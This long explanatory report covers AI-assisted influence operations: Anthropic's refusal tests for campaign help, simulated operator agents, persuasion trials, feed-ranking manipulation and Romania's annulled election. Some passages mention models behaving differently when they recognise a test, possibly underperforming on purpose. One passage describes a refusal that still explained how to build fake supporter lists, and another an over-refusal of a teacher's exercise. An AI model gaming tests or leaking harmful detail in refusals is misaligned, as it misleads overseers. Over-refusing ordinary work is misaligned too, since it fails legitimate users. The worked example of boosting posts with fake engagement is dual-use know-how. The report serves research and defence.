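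Models did worse in longer conversations. The same announcement describes simulated exchanges that follow the step-by-step tactics an influence operator might use. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90 per cent of them and Opus 4.7 in 94 per cent.

A failure rate of 10 per cent matters more if the operator can try again. If each conversation had an independent 10 per cent chance of producing an inappropriate response, the chance of at least one such response in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With a failure rate of 6 per cent, it would be about 46 per cent. A model that responds appropriately 94 per cent of the time may therefore help more than 6 per cent of operators. Real attempts are not independent, however, and repeated attempts give the provider more chances to notice the account. An inappropriate response may also be only a small part of a campaign.

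In July, Anthropic added a set of long conversations about elections. It covers 12 scenarios, including targeting voters psychologically, writing code to help clone an elected official's voice, and packaging invented election claims as viral content. A simulated user makes gradually more harmful demands. Each scenario runs ten times with different personas and conversation lengths, making 120 conversations. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91 per cent of them, or all but about 11.

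The other models in that round scored between 88 and 93 per cent without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its chat product. The margins of error are four to six points, so the test does not show that any of them is safer than the others. Results also shift slightly between rounds. In the chat product, Claude Fable 5 scored 91 per cent in the July report and 93 per cent in Anthropic's September one, after what the company calls routine updates to its evaluations.

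These scores don't show what a failure consists of. In one September conversation, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. Mythos 5.1 refused every time, but its refusals described in prose how to construct such a list. Anthropic acknowledged that this description could save an operator some effort. The model handled another, mixed request well: it wrote a scene for a novel about a deceptive phone call on polling locations but left out the script of the call, because the script would have worked equally well outside the novel.

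Progress has not been steady either. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about influence operations, though the difference between the two models on election integrity was within the margin of error.

The tests are a fair guide to how a model responds to recognisably harmful requests, but much of an operator's real work looks like ordinary office work, as the Takaichi status report did. A request to translate a proposal or tidy a spreadsheet would be hard to put in either half of the 600 messages, because it would be innocent from almost anyone else. Anthropic reports some improvement on requests like these. Opus 5 declined to write reactions to a debate in the voices of several fictional people, explaining that they could serve as templates for astroturfing, though the refusal might have annoyed a teacher preparing a class exercise.

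### Simulating whole societies

Anthropic's test measures how well one model runs a campaign, while academic simulations put many model-driven agents on an artificial social network to study what happens to the network as a whole.

IO Factory, the simulator by Olejnik and colleagues, can include up to 100,000 agents. It runs the same simulated society twice, once with operators and once without. Simulated citizens change their opinions when they talk to each other, even if nobody is trying to manipulate them, so a before-and-after comparison would include changes that the operators didn't cause. "Directional lift" is how much further opinions move in the direction the operators wanted when they are present than when they are absent.

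Suppose that 40 per cent of the citizens support a policy at the beginning, and that support rises to 46 per cent in a run without operators and 49 per cent in a run with them. The lift is the 3-point difference between the two runs, not the 9-point rise from the start. One pair of runs is not enough to establish this lift, because the agents' responses vary by chance and even two runs without operators would end with slightly different levels of support.

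This is the same logic as a controlled experiment, which real campaigns almost never allow because nobody can rerun an election without the campaign. The weakness is that how easily the simulated citizens change their minds depends on the model that simulates them and on the rules the researchers set. Adding more agents makes the result less noisy but does not correct a wrong assumption that all of them share. A directional lift of 3 points would therefore apply only to the simulation. Researchers could still use it to compare two kinds of campaign, or to test whether a countermeasure reduces the lift, provided that the ranking does not change when a different model simulates the citizens.

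In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (October 2025), Orlando, Ye and colleagues placed agents acting as campaign operators among ordinary simulated users and varied how organised the operators were. In the least organised arrangement, the operators only shared a campaign goal. In the next, they also knew which other agents were on their side. In the most organised, they discussed strategy and voted on it.

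As the arrangement became more organised, the campaign agents formed denser clusters, repeated each other's narratives more closely, amplified posts at more similar times and took up the same hashtags faster. Surprisingly, agents that knew who their teammates were but never deliberated coordinated almost as much as those that held votes.

Investigators could therefore encounter a network of accounts that behaves as if somebody were directing it when nobody is. An operator may not need an orchestrator if the accounts can work out the same pattern from a list of their allies. The study shows that models can coordinate, but a coordinated campaign can still have little effect, as Spamouflage did. Neither simulation involved a human audience, so neither can replace persuasion trials, in which researchers measure people's opinions before and after they read a message.

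### Simulated users, model judges and recognised tests

Simulated people are a problem for nearly all of these tests, and Anthropic has some evidence of how artificial they are. It took real conversations between its staff and its programming tool, had a model rewrite the staff's messages from summaries, and tested whether the same model could tell the real conversations from the imitations. More capable models were better at spotting imitations, and this ability was improving faster than their ability to write convincing ones. Mythos Preview's better imitations included natural typos, short messages and commands without explanation.

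These were conversations about software, and social media posts may be easier to imitate. But if the result carries over, the strongest models will increasingly be able to detect that the people in a simulation are simulated. A model that has to win over an audience in such a test may then be learning what works on another copy of Claude rather than on real people.

Model judges have a related weakness, because a judge from the same family as the model it grades may share its blind spots. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to grade its tests of political even-handedness. Detailed criteria help, since it is easier to check whether an account survived a ban than whether a post was emotionally moving. Anthropic rewrote the marking scheme of its campaign test in July partly to make the grading more objective and consistent, which suggests that the earlier scores depended more on judgement than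 readers might assume from the decimal places.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts from a general behavioural audit, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge model scored the result.

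These percentages come from the audit, not the influence test, so they can't be applied directly to the campaign scores. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because awareness could distort the two kinds of test differently. A helpful-only model that recognises a simulation might hold back and appear less able than it is, although Anthropic found little sign of this in Opus 5. It might also act more boldly than it would with real people at stake. A released model might refuse more firmly in an obvious test than in the middle of an ordinary-looking job, which would make the refusal scores too good.

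Results from simulated platforms could also overstate or understate how useful a model would be in a real campaign. Real platforms can use IP addresses and other signals that a simulation may not reproduce, and real audiences mostly ignore strangers. Both would make a real campaign harder than a simulated one. But the test measures what a model does almost alone, while most operators in the published cases kept people in charge and gave the model parts of the work. A model that is bad at keeping accounts from being suspended may still be very useful to a team that already knows how to do it.

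The campaign test results include no score for human operators, so nobody can say whether 29.5 out of 32 is better than an experienced troll farm would score. A more informative experiment would give the same simulated campaign to several teams of people, let half the teams use a helpful-only model, and compare their scores and the hours they needed. The audience would still be artificial, but the difference between the two groups would directly measure how much the model helps an operator.

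## Estimating how far model-written messages change minds

In a persuasion trial, people first rate how far they agree with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. As in a drug trial, a computer then randomly assigns each person to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to a control group that chats about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, a gap between the groups' final ratings that is too large to be luck must come from the conversation.

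If the first group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 49, the effect is 9 percentage points. Everybody may have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so this does not mean that 9 per cent of people changed sides. In trials that count supporters instead of averaging ratings, a 9-point effect means nine more supporters for every hundred people. Researchers may also contact the same people weeks or months later to see how much of the change is left.

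### The large trials of 2025

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points.

Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive, a difference of 2.9 points, so the message alone must have moved people by about 7 points. The figure for the message is more relevant to most influence operations, which publish posts and articles and rarely hold conversations.

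Instructions and training mattered more than the size of the model. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. The researchers also built a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a participant's opinion, and had the chatbot send the reply with the highest predicted shift out of a dozen or more. This increased the shift produced by a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator could run a model this small privately, but copying the method would be harder, because the researchers trained their predictor on more than 56,000 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions.

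Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. One reason may be that any chatbot learns about a person during the conversation and can adapt without being given personal data beforehand. The trial also tested only the use of personal data to word arguments. It did not test using the data to decide whom to approach and about what, as the Malaysian election platform did when it sorted voters.

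The most persuasive models were also less accurate. The researchers rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when they told it to use facts. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive feature they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect.

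Rand was also a senior author of a study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, in which chatbots argued for candidates in national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University release (Waldron, 2026), gives the main results. Among more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

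Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these effects with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the chatbot effects are changes in how warmly people rated a candidate, and according to Science News, the American chatbots seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. About a third of the effect remained after a month, similar to the 36 to 42 per cent that Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

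### Trials with newer models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against skilled people. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues and prepare in advance. Ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3, and AI by 4.6 more than the debaters. AI also beat professional canvassers at changing opinions and at raising money for charity.

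The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. A covert persona faces much the same restriction, because people will soon stop believing in an invented neighbour who answers every remark with 300 words in under a second. An operator may therefore have to give up most of the model's advantage over a skilled person, but could still run many such conversations at once.

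Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep returning to them.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) invited participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Of the eight approaches tested, the fact-heavy one was the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. The gains in signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Many influence operations aim to stir up people who already agree with them, so a trial that measures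 only opinions could miss the effect their operators want.

### A propaganda site and a Reddit forum

Little of the evidence comes from sources other than surveys. The best of it concerns DC Weekly, a website in a Russian influence operation that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other sites almost word for word. It then began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. The change was easy to date because the model's notes to the site's operators sometimes appeared in the published articles.

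For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 of the site's articles from before and after the switch. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. To compare persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. Both sets increased agreement with the article's main claim, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases.

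The operators got more material without losing quality, but the material did not become more persuasive. The earlier articles were copies of professional work, so the model had matched a fairly high standard. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed at the site in the same month. The rewritten news was mostly background that made the site look genuine. The site's best-known success was a false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, which reached members of the US Congress. That story was one of a small number that were carefully invented.

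A second field study is much harder to use as evidence. In April 2025, news broke that University of Zurich researchers had tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers counted "deltas", which posters award to comments that have changed their view. According to a draft of the study reported by iAfrica, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and forum users never voiced a suspicion that AI had written them.

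The forum's members had not agreed to take part, and its moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval but had warned the principal investigator. The university told 404 Media, in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the committee's advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal action. According to The Decoder, the researchers defended the work as a way to understand and resist manipulation, while the moderators feared that publication would encourage more secret experiments.

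The team decided not to publish, so outsiders cannot check which human comments it used for comparison or whether the AI accounts answered easier posts. The figure of three to six times is therefore best left out of any estimate. Even if it is right, it was measured only on people who had asked strangers to change their minds.

### From a trial to a campaign

Participants in trials are paid for their attention. They talk with the AI for several minutes, and nobody from the other side interrupts. In the election study, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. An operator's posts on a social network compete with everything else on the screen, including replies saying the story is false.

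For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and got 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about it.

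The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by about 21 points with the open conversation. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did see it mentioned mostly got a passing remark. Users in this group also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

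In a separate one-off trial, the platform's two models moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, so a weak model does not explain the result. One was from the Claude Sonnet family, which Velez and colleagues describe as generally more persuasive than rival models, citing *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Timing explains some of the tenfold gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many covert remarks were days or weeks old. The experiment also imitates a company that manipulates its own users, and someone running fake accounts would not start with four weeks of built-up trust.

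A rough estimate for a campaign multiplies three numbers:

people changed = people reached × share who attend × effect per person

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, provide figures for the second and third. They advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. In their survey trial, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 5 points, measured a month later.

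An open campaign in Wisconsin got a similar response in 2026. A political group had an AI assistant text more than a million voters before a state Supreme Court election, which led to more than 10,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 voters texted, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the assistant introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions.

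The first row below shows the result if the messages reach a million people, 1 per cent of them pay attention and the effect is 5 points. Each of the other rows changes one of these numbers.

| Assumption | Reached | Share who attend | Effect | People changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 1% | 5 points | 500 |
| Much larger audience | 10,000,000 | 1% | 5 points | 5,000 |
| Small audience | 10,000 | 1% | 5 points | 5 |
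| Little interest | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 5 points | 50 |
| Everyone attends, as in a trial | 1,000,000 | 100% | 5 points | 50,000 |
| Model twice as persuasive | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 points | 1,000 |
| Effect shrinks outside the survey | 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.7 points | 70 |

The last row uses the judgement of 12 academics and campaign professionals whom Chen and colleagues surveyed. Their median guess was that a video advertisement keeps 14 per cent of its trial effect in the real world, though individual answers ran from 1 to 60 per cent. Nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots.

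Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but some are much easier to change than others. The best models in the 2026 trial were less than twice as persuasive as elite debaters, while audience sizes differ by factors of thousands. The most popular meme from the operation against Sanae Takaichi got 108 views on Pixiv. If every viewer had responded like a participant in Chen and colleagues' trial, about five would have changed their position. An operator with a small audience would gain far more from reaching more people than from using a better model.

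The estimate ignores people who read a message without replying, and it treats those who reply as typical, although they may already agree or be too committed to change their minds. It also assumes that the messages come from strangers. The MEK-linked network described earlier used an agent to talk to a real activist's contacts, who had a reason to answer and to trust what they read. A campaign like that could persuade a larger share of the people it contacts than the table suggests. It would reach far fewer people, but 500 votes are enough to decide some local elections.

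Estimates of cost are even more sensitive to assumptions. Chen and colleagues estimated that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with video advertisements. But they assumed that chatbots keep all of their trial effect and that advertisements keep only 1 per cent, the lowest answer any expert gave. With the median answer of 14 per cent, the advertisements would cost about $7 a vote, far less than the chatbots.

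### Campaigns that do not need to persuade

All of this assumes that operators want to win arguments, and many may not. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to swing elections soon and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions. Wang, in *Generative Propaganda Explained*, describes Chinese operations in Taiwan as attempts to change what feels normal online.

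One way to change minds is to fake a consensus. In an operation OpenAI called "Sneer Review", Chinese operators used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game, then an article claiming the game had met a widespread backlash, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). Repetition may help even when the argument is poor. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses the "illusory truth effect", the well-established tendency to find a claim more believable after seeing it several times. A model can reword the claim each time so that it looks like the opinion of many people.

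Other operations wear people down. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes how the pro-Russian Operation Overload emails its own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate. Every request takes up somebody's time, and a newsroom that publishes a correction also shows the fake to its readers. Harassment can also succeed without changing anyone's opinion if a journalist or candidate decides to stop speaking.

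Persuasion trials would miss nearly all of this, because they measure what participants think about an issue. They rarely measure what participants believe other people think, or whether they would still be willing to state their own view in public. A trial could measure both by showing people a feed with or without a cluster of fake accounts. Until researchers run more trials like this, the rival view rests mainly on what operators do, which is weak evidence that their tactics work.

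The low attention figures count against the version of the rival view in which operations work by making an opinion look popular. Like persuasion, that requires an audience, and hardly anyone sees these hashtags. The figures don't show that harassment is ineffective, because only the target has to read the messages.

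## Measuring how feeds and chatbots spread manipulative content

On large social networks, a campaign's reach depends heavily on the recommender system. An operator with hardly any followers can still get an audience if the system ranks its posts highly for strangers.

### How a feed ranks posts

X publishes the code behind its "For You" feed, most recently in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). The system first gathers candidates, which are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that might interest the user. A model then predicts how likely this user is to react to each candidate in various ways, such as liking it, replying or reporting it. dicemanorama (2026), an independent guide to the code, counts 19 predicted reactions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

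score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

It then ranks the posts by score. Filters remove posts the user should not see, such as those that break the platform's rules, and in practice some filtering happens before scoring.

Reactions that suggest a user dislikes a post have negative weights. In the version of the algorithm Twitter released in 2023, a report had a weight of about −369 and a reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of +75, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again*.

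Suppose a feed has one place for two candidate posts, a genuine one by a local newspaper and one by an operator. The weights and probabilities below are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Newspaper's post | Operator's post | Operator's post after fake engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Share | 5 | 1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Report | −100 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
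| **Score** | | **0.18** | **0.01** | **0.22** |

At first, the newspaper's post scores much higher than the operator's. Then a few hundred fake accounts reply to the operator's post and like it soon after it appears. If the model uses early reactions to predict what other people will do, its predictions for the operator's post rise and the post overtakes the newspaper's. Most of the gain comes from replies, which have a high weight in this example.

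A platform can discount reactions from new or suspicious accounts. If it counted the fake reactions at a tenth of their value, and the predictions rose by only a tenth as much, the operator's post would score about 0.03 and stay well behind. Personalised predictions also help, because likes from accounts with nothing in common with a user are poor evidence of what that user wants. Negative weights push down posts that real people report, although an operator could abuse this by reporting its opponents. Removing the fake accounts works best early, because once real users have started to react, their engagement can keep the post spreading without the fake accounts.

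### Four ways to measure amplification

Researchers cannot tell from the code alone how much a feed favours manipulative content, because that depends on what the model has learned from users' behaviour. They therefore measure amplification, which is how much more often people see something than they would if the posts were in some other order.

The cheapest method is to create test accounts with invented interests and record what the feed shows them. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure beyond their own followers. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports a similar tilt on TikTok.

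Test accounts follow a script, and some watch nothing but misinformation, which few real people do. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits using such accounts were hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) notes that the platform's frequent updates may affect the study's testing software.

Researchers can instead ask real users to donate data on what they see. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) ran a fixed set of searches and videos through volunteers' own YouTube accounts to test whether their viewing histories led YouTube to show them election misinformation. This avoids relying on invented viewing histories, but people who agree to share their data may not be typical users. Browser extensions, a common way of collecting the data, also miss what people see in phone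 apps. Donated data alone can't show why a feed contains what it does, since someone who sees a lot of angry posts may simply follow angry people.

Comparing the feed with a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from followed accounts, partly solves this problem. But the chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because the algorithm may have suggested many of the accounts a person follows, and people may write angrier posts because they have learned that the algorithm promotes them. Both effects would make the algorithm's influence look smaller than it is.

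None of these methods shows whether a feed changes anyone's opinions. To find that out, researchers have to run randomised trials on real feeds. Because these trials change the feeds of only a small share of users, they can't show how politicians, newspapers or operators would behave if the whole platform changed.

### What Twitter's ranking favoured

The most detailed comparison with a chronological feed is by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

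The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Reading the algorithm's selection also made people feel slightly worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, but rated its political tweets lower. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, there was less anger and hostility, mostly because posts from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore make a feed calmer but more one-sided.

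These results are about divisive content in general, most of which comes from real people. They suggest that an operator could benefit from the ranking without faking engagement, by posting the kind of angry partisan material that already does well.

The ranking also favours posts that are already popular, which works against most operators. A later study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), found that the median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Some of those likes must result from the algorithm's promotion, but the gap still helps explain why so many of the operations described earlier had almost no audience.

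### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. For several years this was the best evidence available, and it suggested that feed algorithms had little political influence.

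Gauthier and colleagues tested X's feeds in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

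Turning the algorithm on shifted opinions in a conservative direction. Participants who switched to it were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelenskyy. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected polarisation or which party people supported.

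The explanation may be that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed participants 27 per cent more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. People who turned it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feed too. This could explain the Meta result, because users who lost the algorithm in 2020 still followed the accounts it had led them to. Rules that limit personalised feeds for children could also affect those who have never had such a feed differently from those who give one up.

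The explanation is plausible but not certain, because participants had picked their original feeds themselves, and those who had actively chosen the chronological one may react differently to new content. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but couldn't rule out differences in personality.

A third approach keeps the algorithm but moves particular posts. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A browser extension used a language model to find posts in each user's feed that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

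A week later, participants who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American society, but both estimates are uncertain. The first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but the researchers found no such effect in the survey afterwards. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience.

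| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | Up to three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Algorithm on | Seven weeks | More conservative opinions, no change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Algorithm off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | One week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |

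These findings conflict less than they seem to. Swapping one whole feed for another changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to one kind of post by 91 per cent, so it's not surprising that they found an effect on polarisation where others did not. The studies also measured different outcomes, and opinions about a current investigation are probably easier to shift than loyalty to a party. Platforms change too, so results from Facebook in 2020 may not hold for X in 2023, or for either platform now.

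*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that tested five alternative rankings across Facebook, X and Reddit, and reports reduced polarisation without lost engagement. The experiment also shows how hard it is to study feeds from outside the platforms. Of the 17,095 people who installed its browser extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it the following January. People who kept it for months may not be typical users.

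These experiments show that ranking can change political attitudes by a few points, which is enough to take manipulated ranking seriously. But none of them involved adding an operator's posts to people's feeds, so they can't show how much any particular campaign gained from manipulated ranking.

### Romania's annulled election

The most serious claim about a manipulated feed concerns Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November with 22.94 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence notes about the campaign, and on 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court annulled the entire election. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes these events.

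*The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes three methods that Georgescu's supporters allegedly used on TikTok. Coordinated accounts faked engagement, which also triggered the platform's search recommendations. Influencers took part in at least one campaign that praised an unnamed ideal candidate without disclosing that it was political marketing. Supporters also sent virtual gifts during livestreams to amplify political content.

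According to an intelligence file described in the University of Portsmouth's *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*, 25,000 pro-Georgescu accounts became highly active two weeks before the vote, and nearly 800 of them dated from 2016. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, studied the case for lessons that might apply to France. According to Brussels Signal's *French watchdog warns against Romanian-style digital interference* (2025), it found that the campaign had recruited more than 100 influencers with over 8 million followers between them, and that coordinated comments then appeared under their videos, apparently to trigger TikTok's recommendations.

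Other sources now support some of this. TikTok initially said it had removed a network of 78 accounts promoting Georgescu, with just 1,781 followers. The European Digital Media Observatory considered this network small compared with the wider activity. In 2025, TikTok reported a much larger network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had posted comments promoting Georgescu and the far-right party AUR. That is close to the 25,000 in the intelligence file, but it doesn't prove that they were the same accounts. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates the network's activity to December 2024, which would be too late to explain the first-round result.

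There is also evidence of undeclared money. Georgescu told the electoral authority that he had spent nothing on his campaign. OSW's *Romania Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024) reports that, according to declassified files, Bogdan Peșchir, who owned an IT company, had spent about €1 million promoting him on TikTok. Prosecutors later charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery involving $879,000, VSquare reported. They also charged Georgescu with six offences, but none concerned the TikTok campaign itself.

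Russia's role is harder to establish. The intelligence notes suggested a "state actor" and pointed to Russia only indirectly. In September 2025, Romania's general prosecutor published a report on a Russian-linked network of advertising companies, cloned news sites and more than 2,000 Facebook pages. According to the Green European Journal's *The unfinished story of Romania's annulled election*, this network allegedly spent a long time building receptive audiences, then switched to supporting Georgescu shortly before the vote. This strengthens the case that a Russian-linked operation existed, but doesn't show that the same people controlled the TikTok accounts or paid the influencers.

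The court's reasoning depended less on Russia than many accounts suggest. Its main grounds included the misuse of platforms' algorithms, election material without the required labels and Georgescu's declaration of zero spending (Dobrescu, 2025, *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*). In November 2026, Romania's current president, Nicușor Dan, said that the court had annulled the vote because of undeclared spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). Later that day he clarified that there might still have been attempts at interference (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”*). In December he said that Georgescu did have connections with Russia and that a forthcoming report would give details (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). He had originally suggested that the report would appear by January 2026.

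The biggest gap in the evidence is whether the campaign that manipulated TikTok changed the result. Neither the court nor the prosecutors showed how many votes it moved. Romanians also had their own reasons to vote against the establishment, and the runner-up, Elena Lasconi, was another critic of the political class. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters, says that courts should annul elections only when irregularities can be shown to have affected the outcome. *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (Rachieru, 2026) describes a report of more than 400 pages in which AUR disputes the annulment. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint without assessing the evidence about TikTok, mainly because the right to free elections that he relied on covers legislatures and not this kind of presidency.

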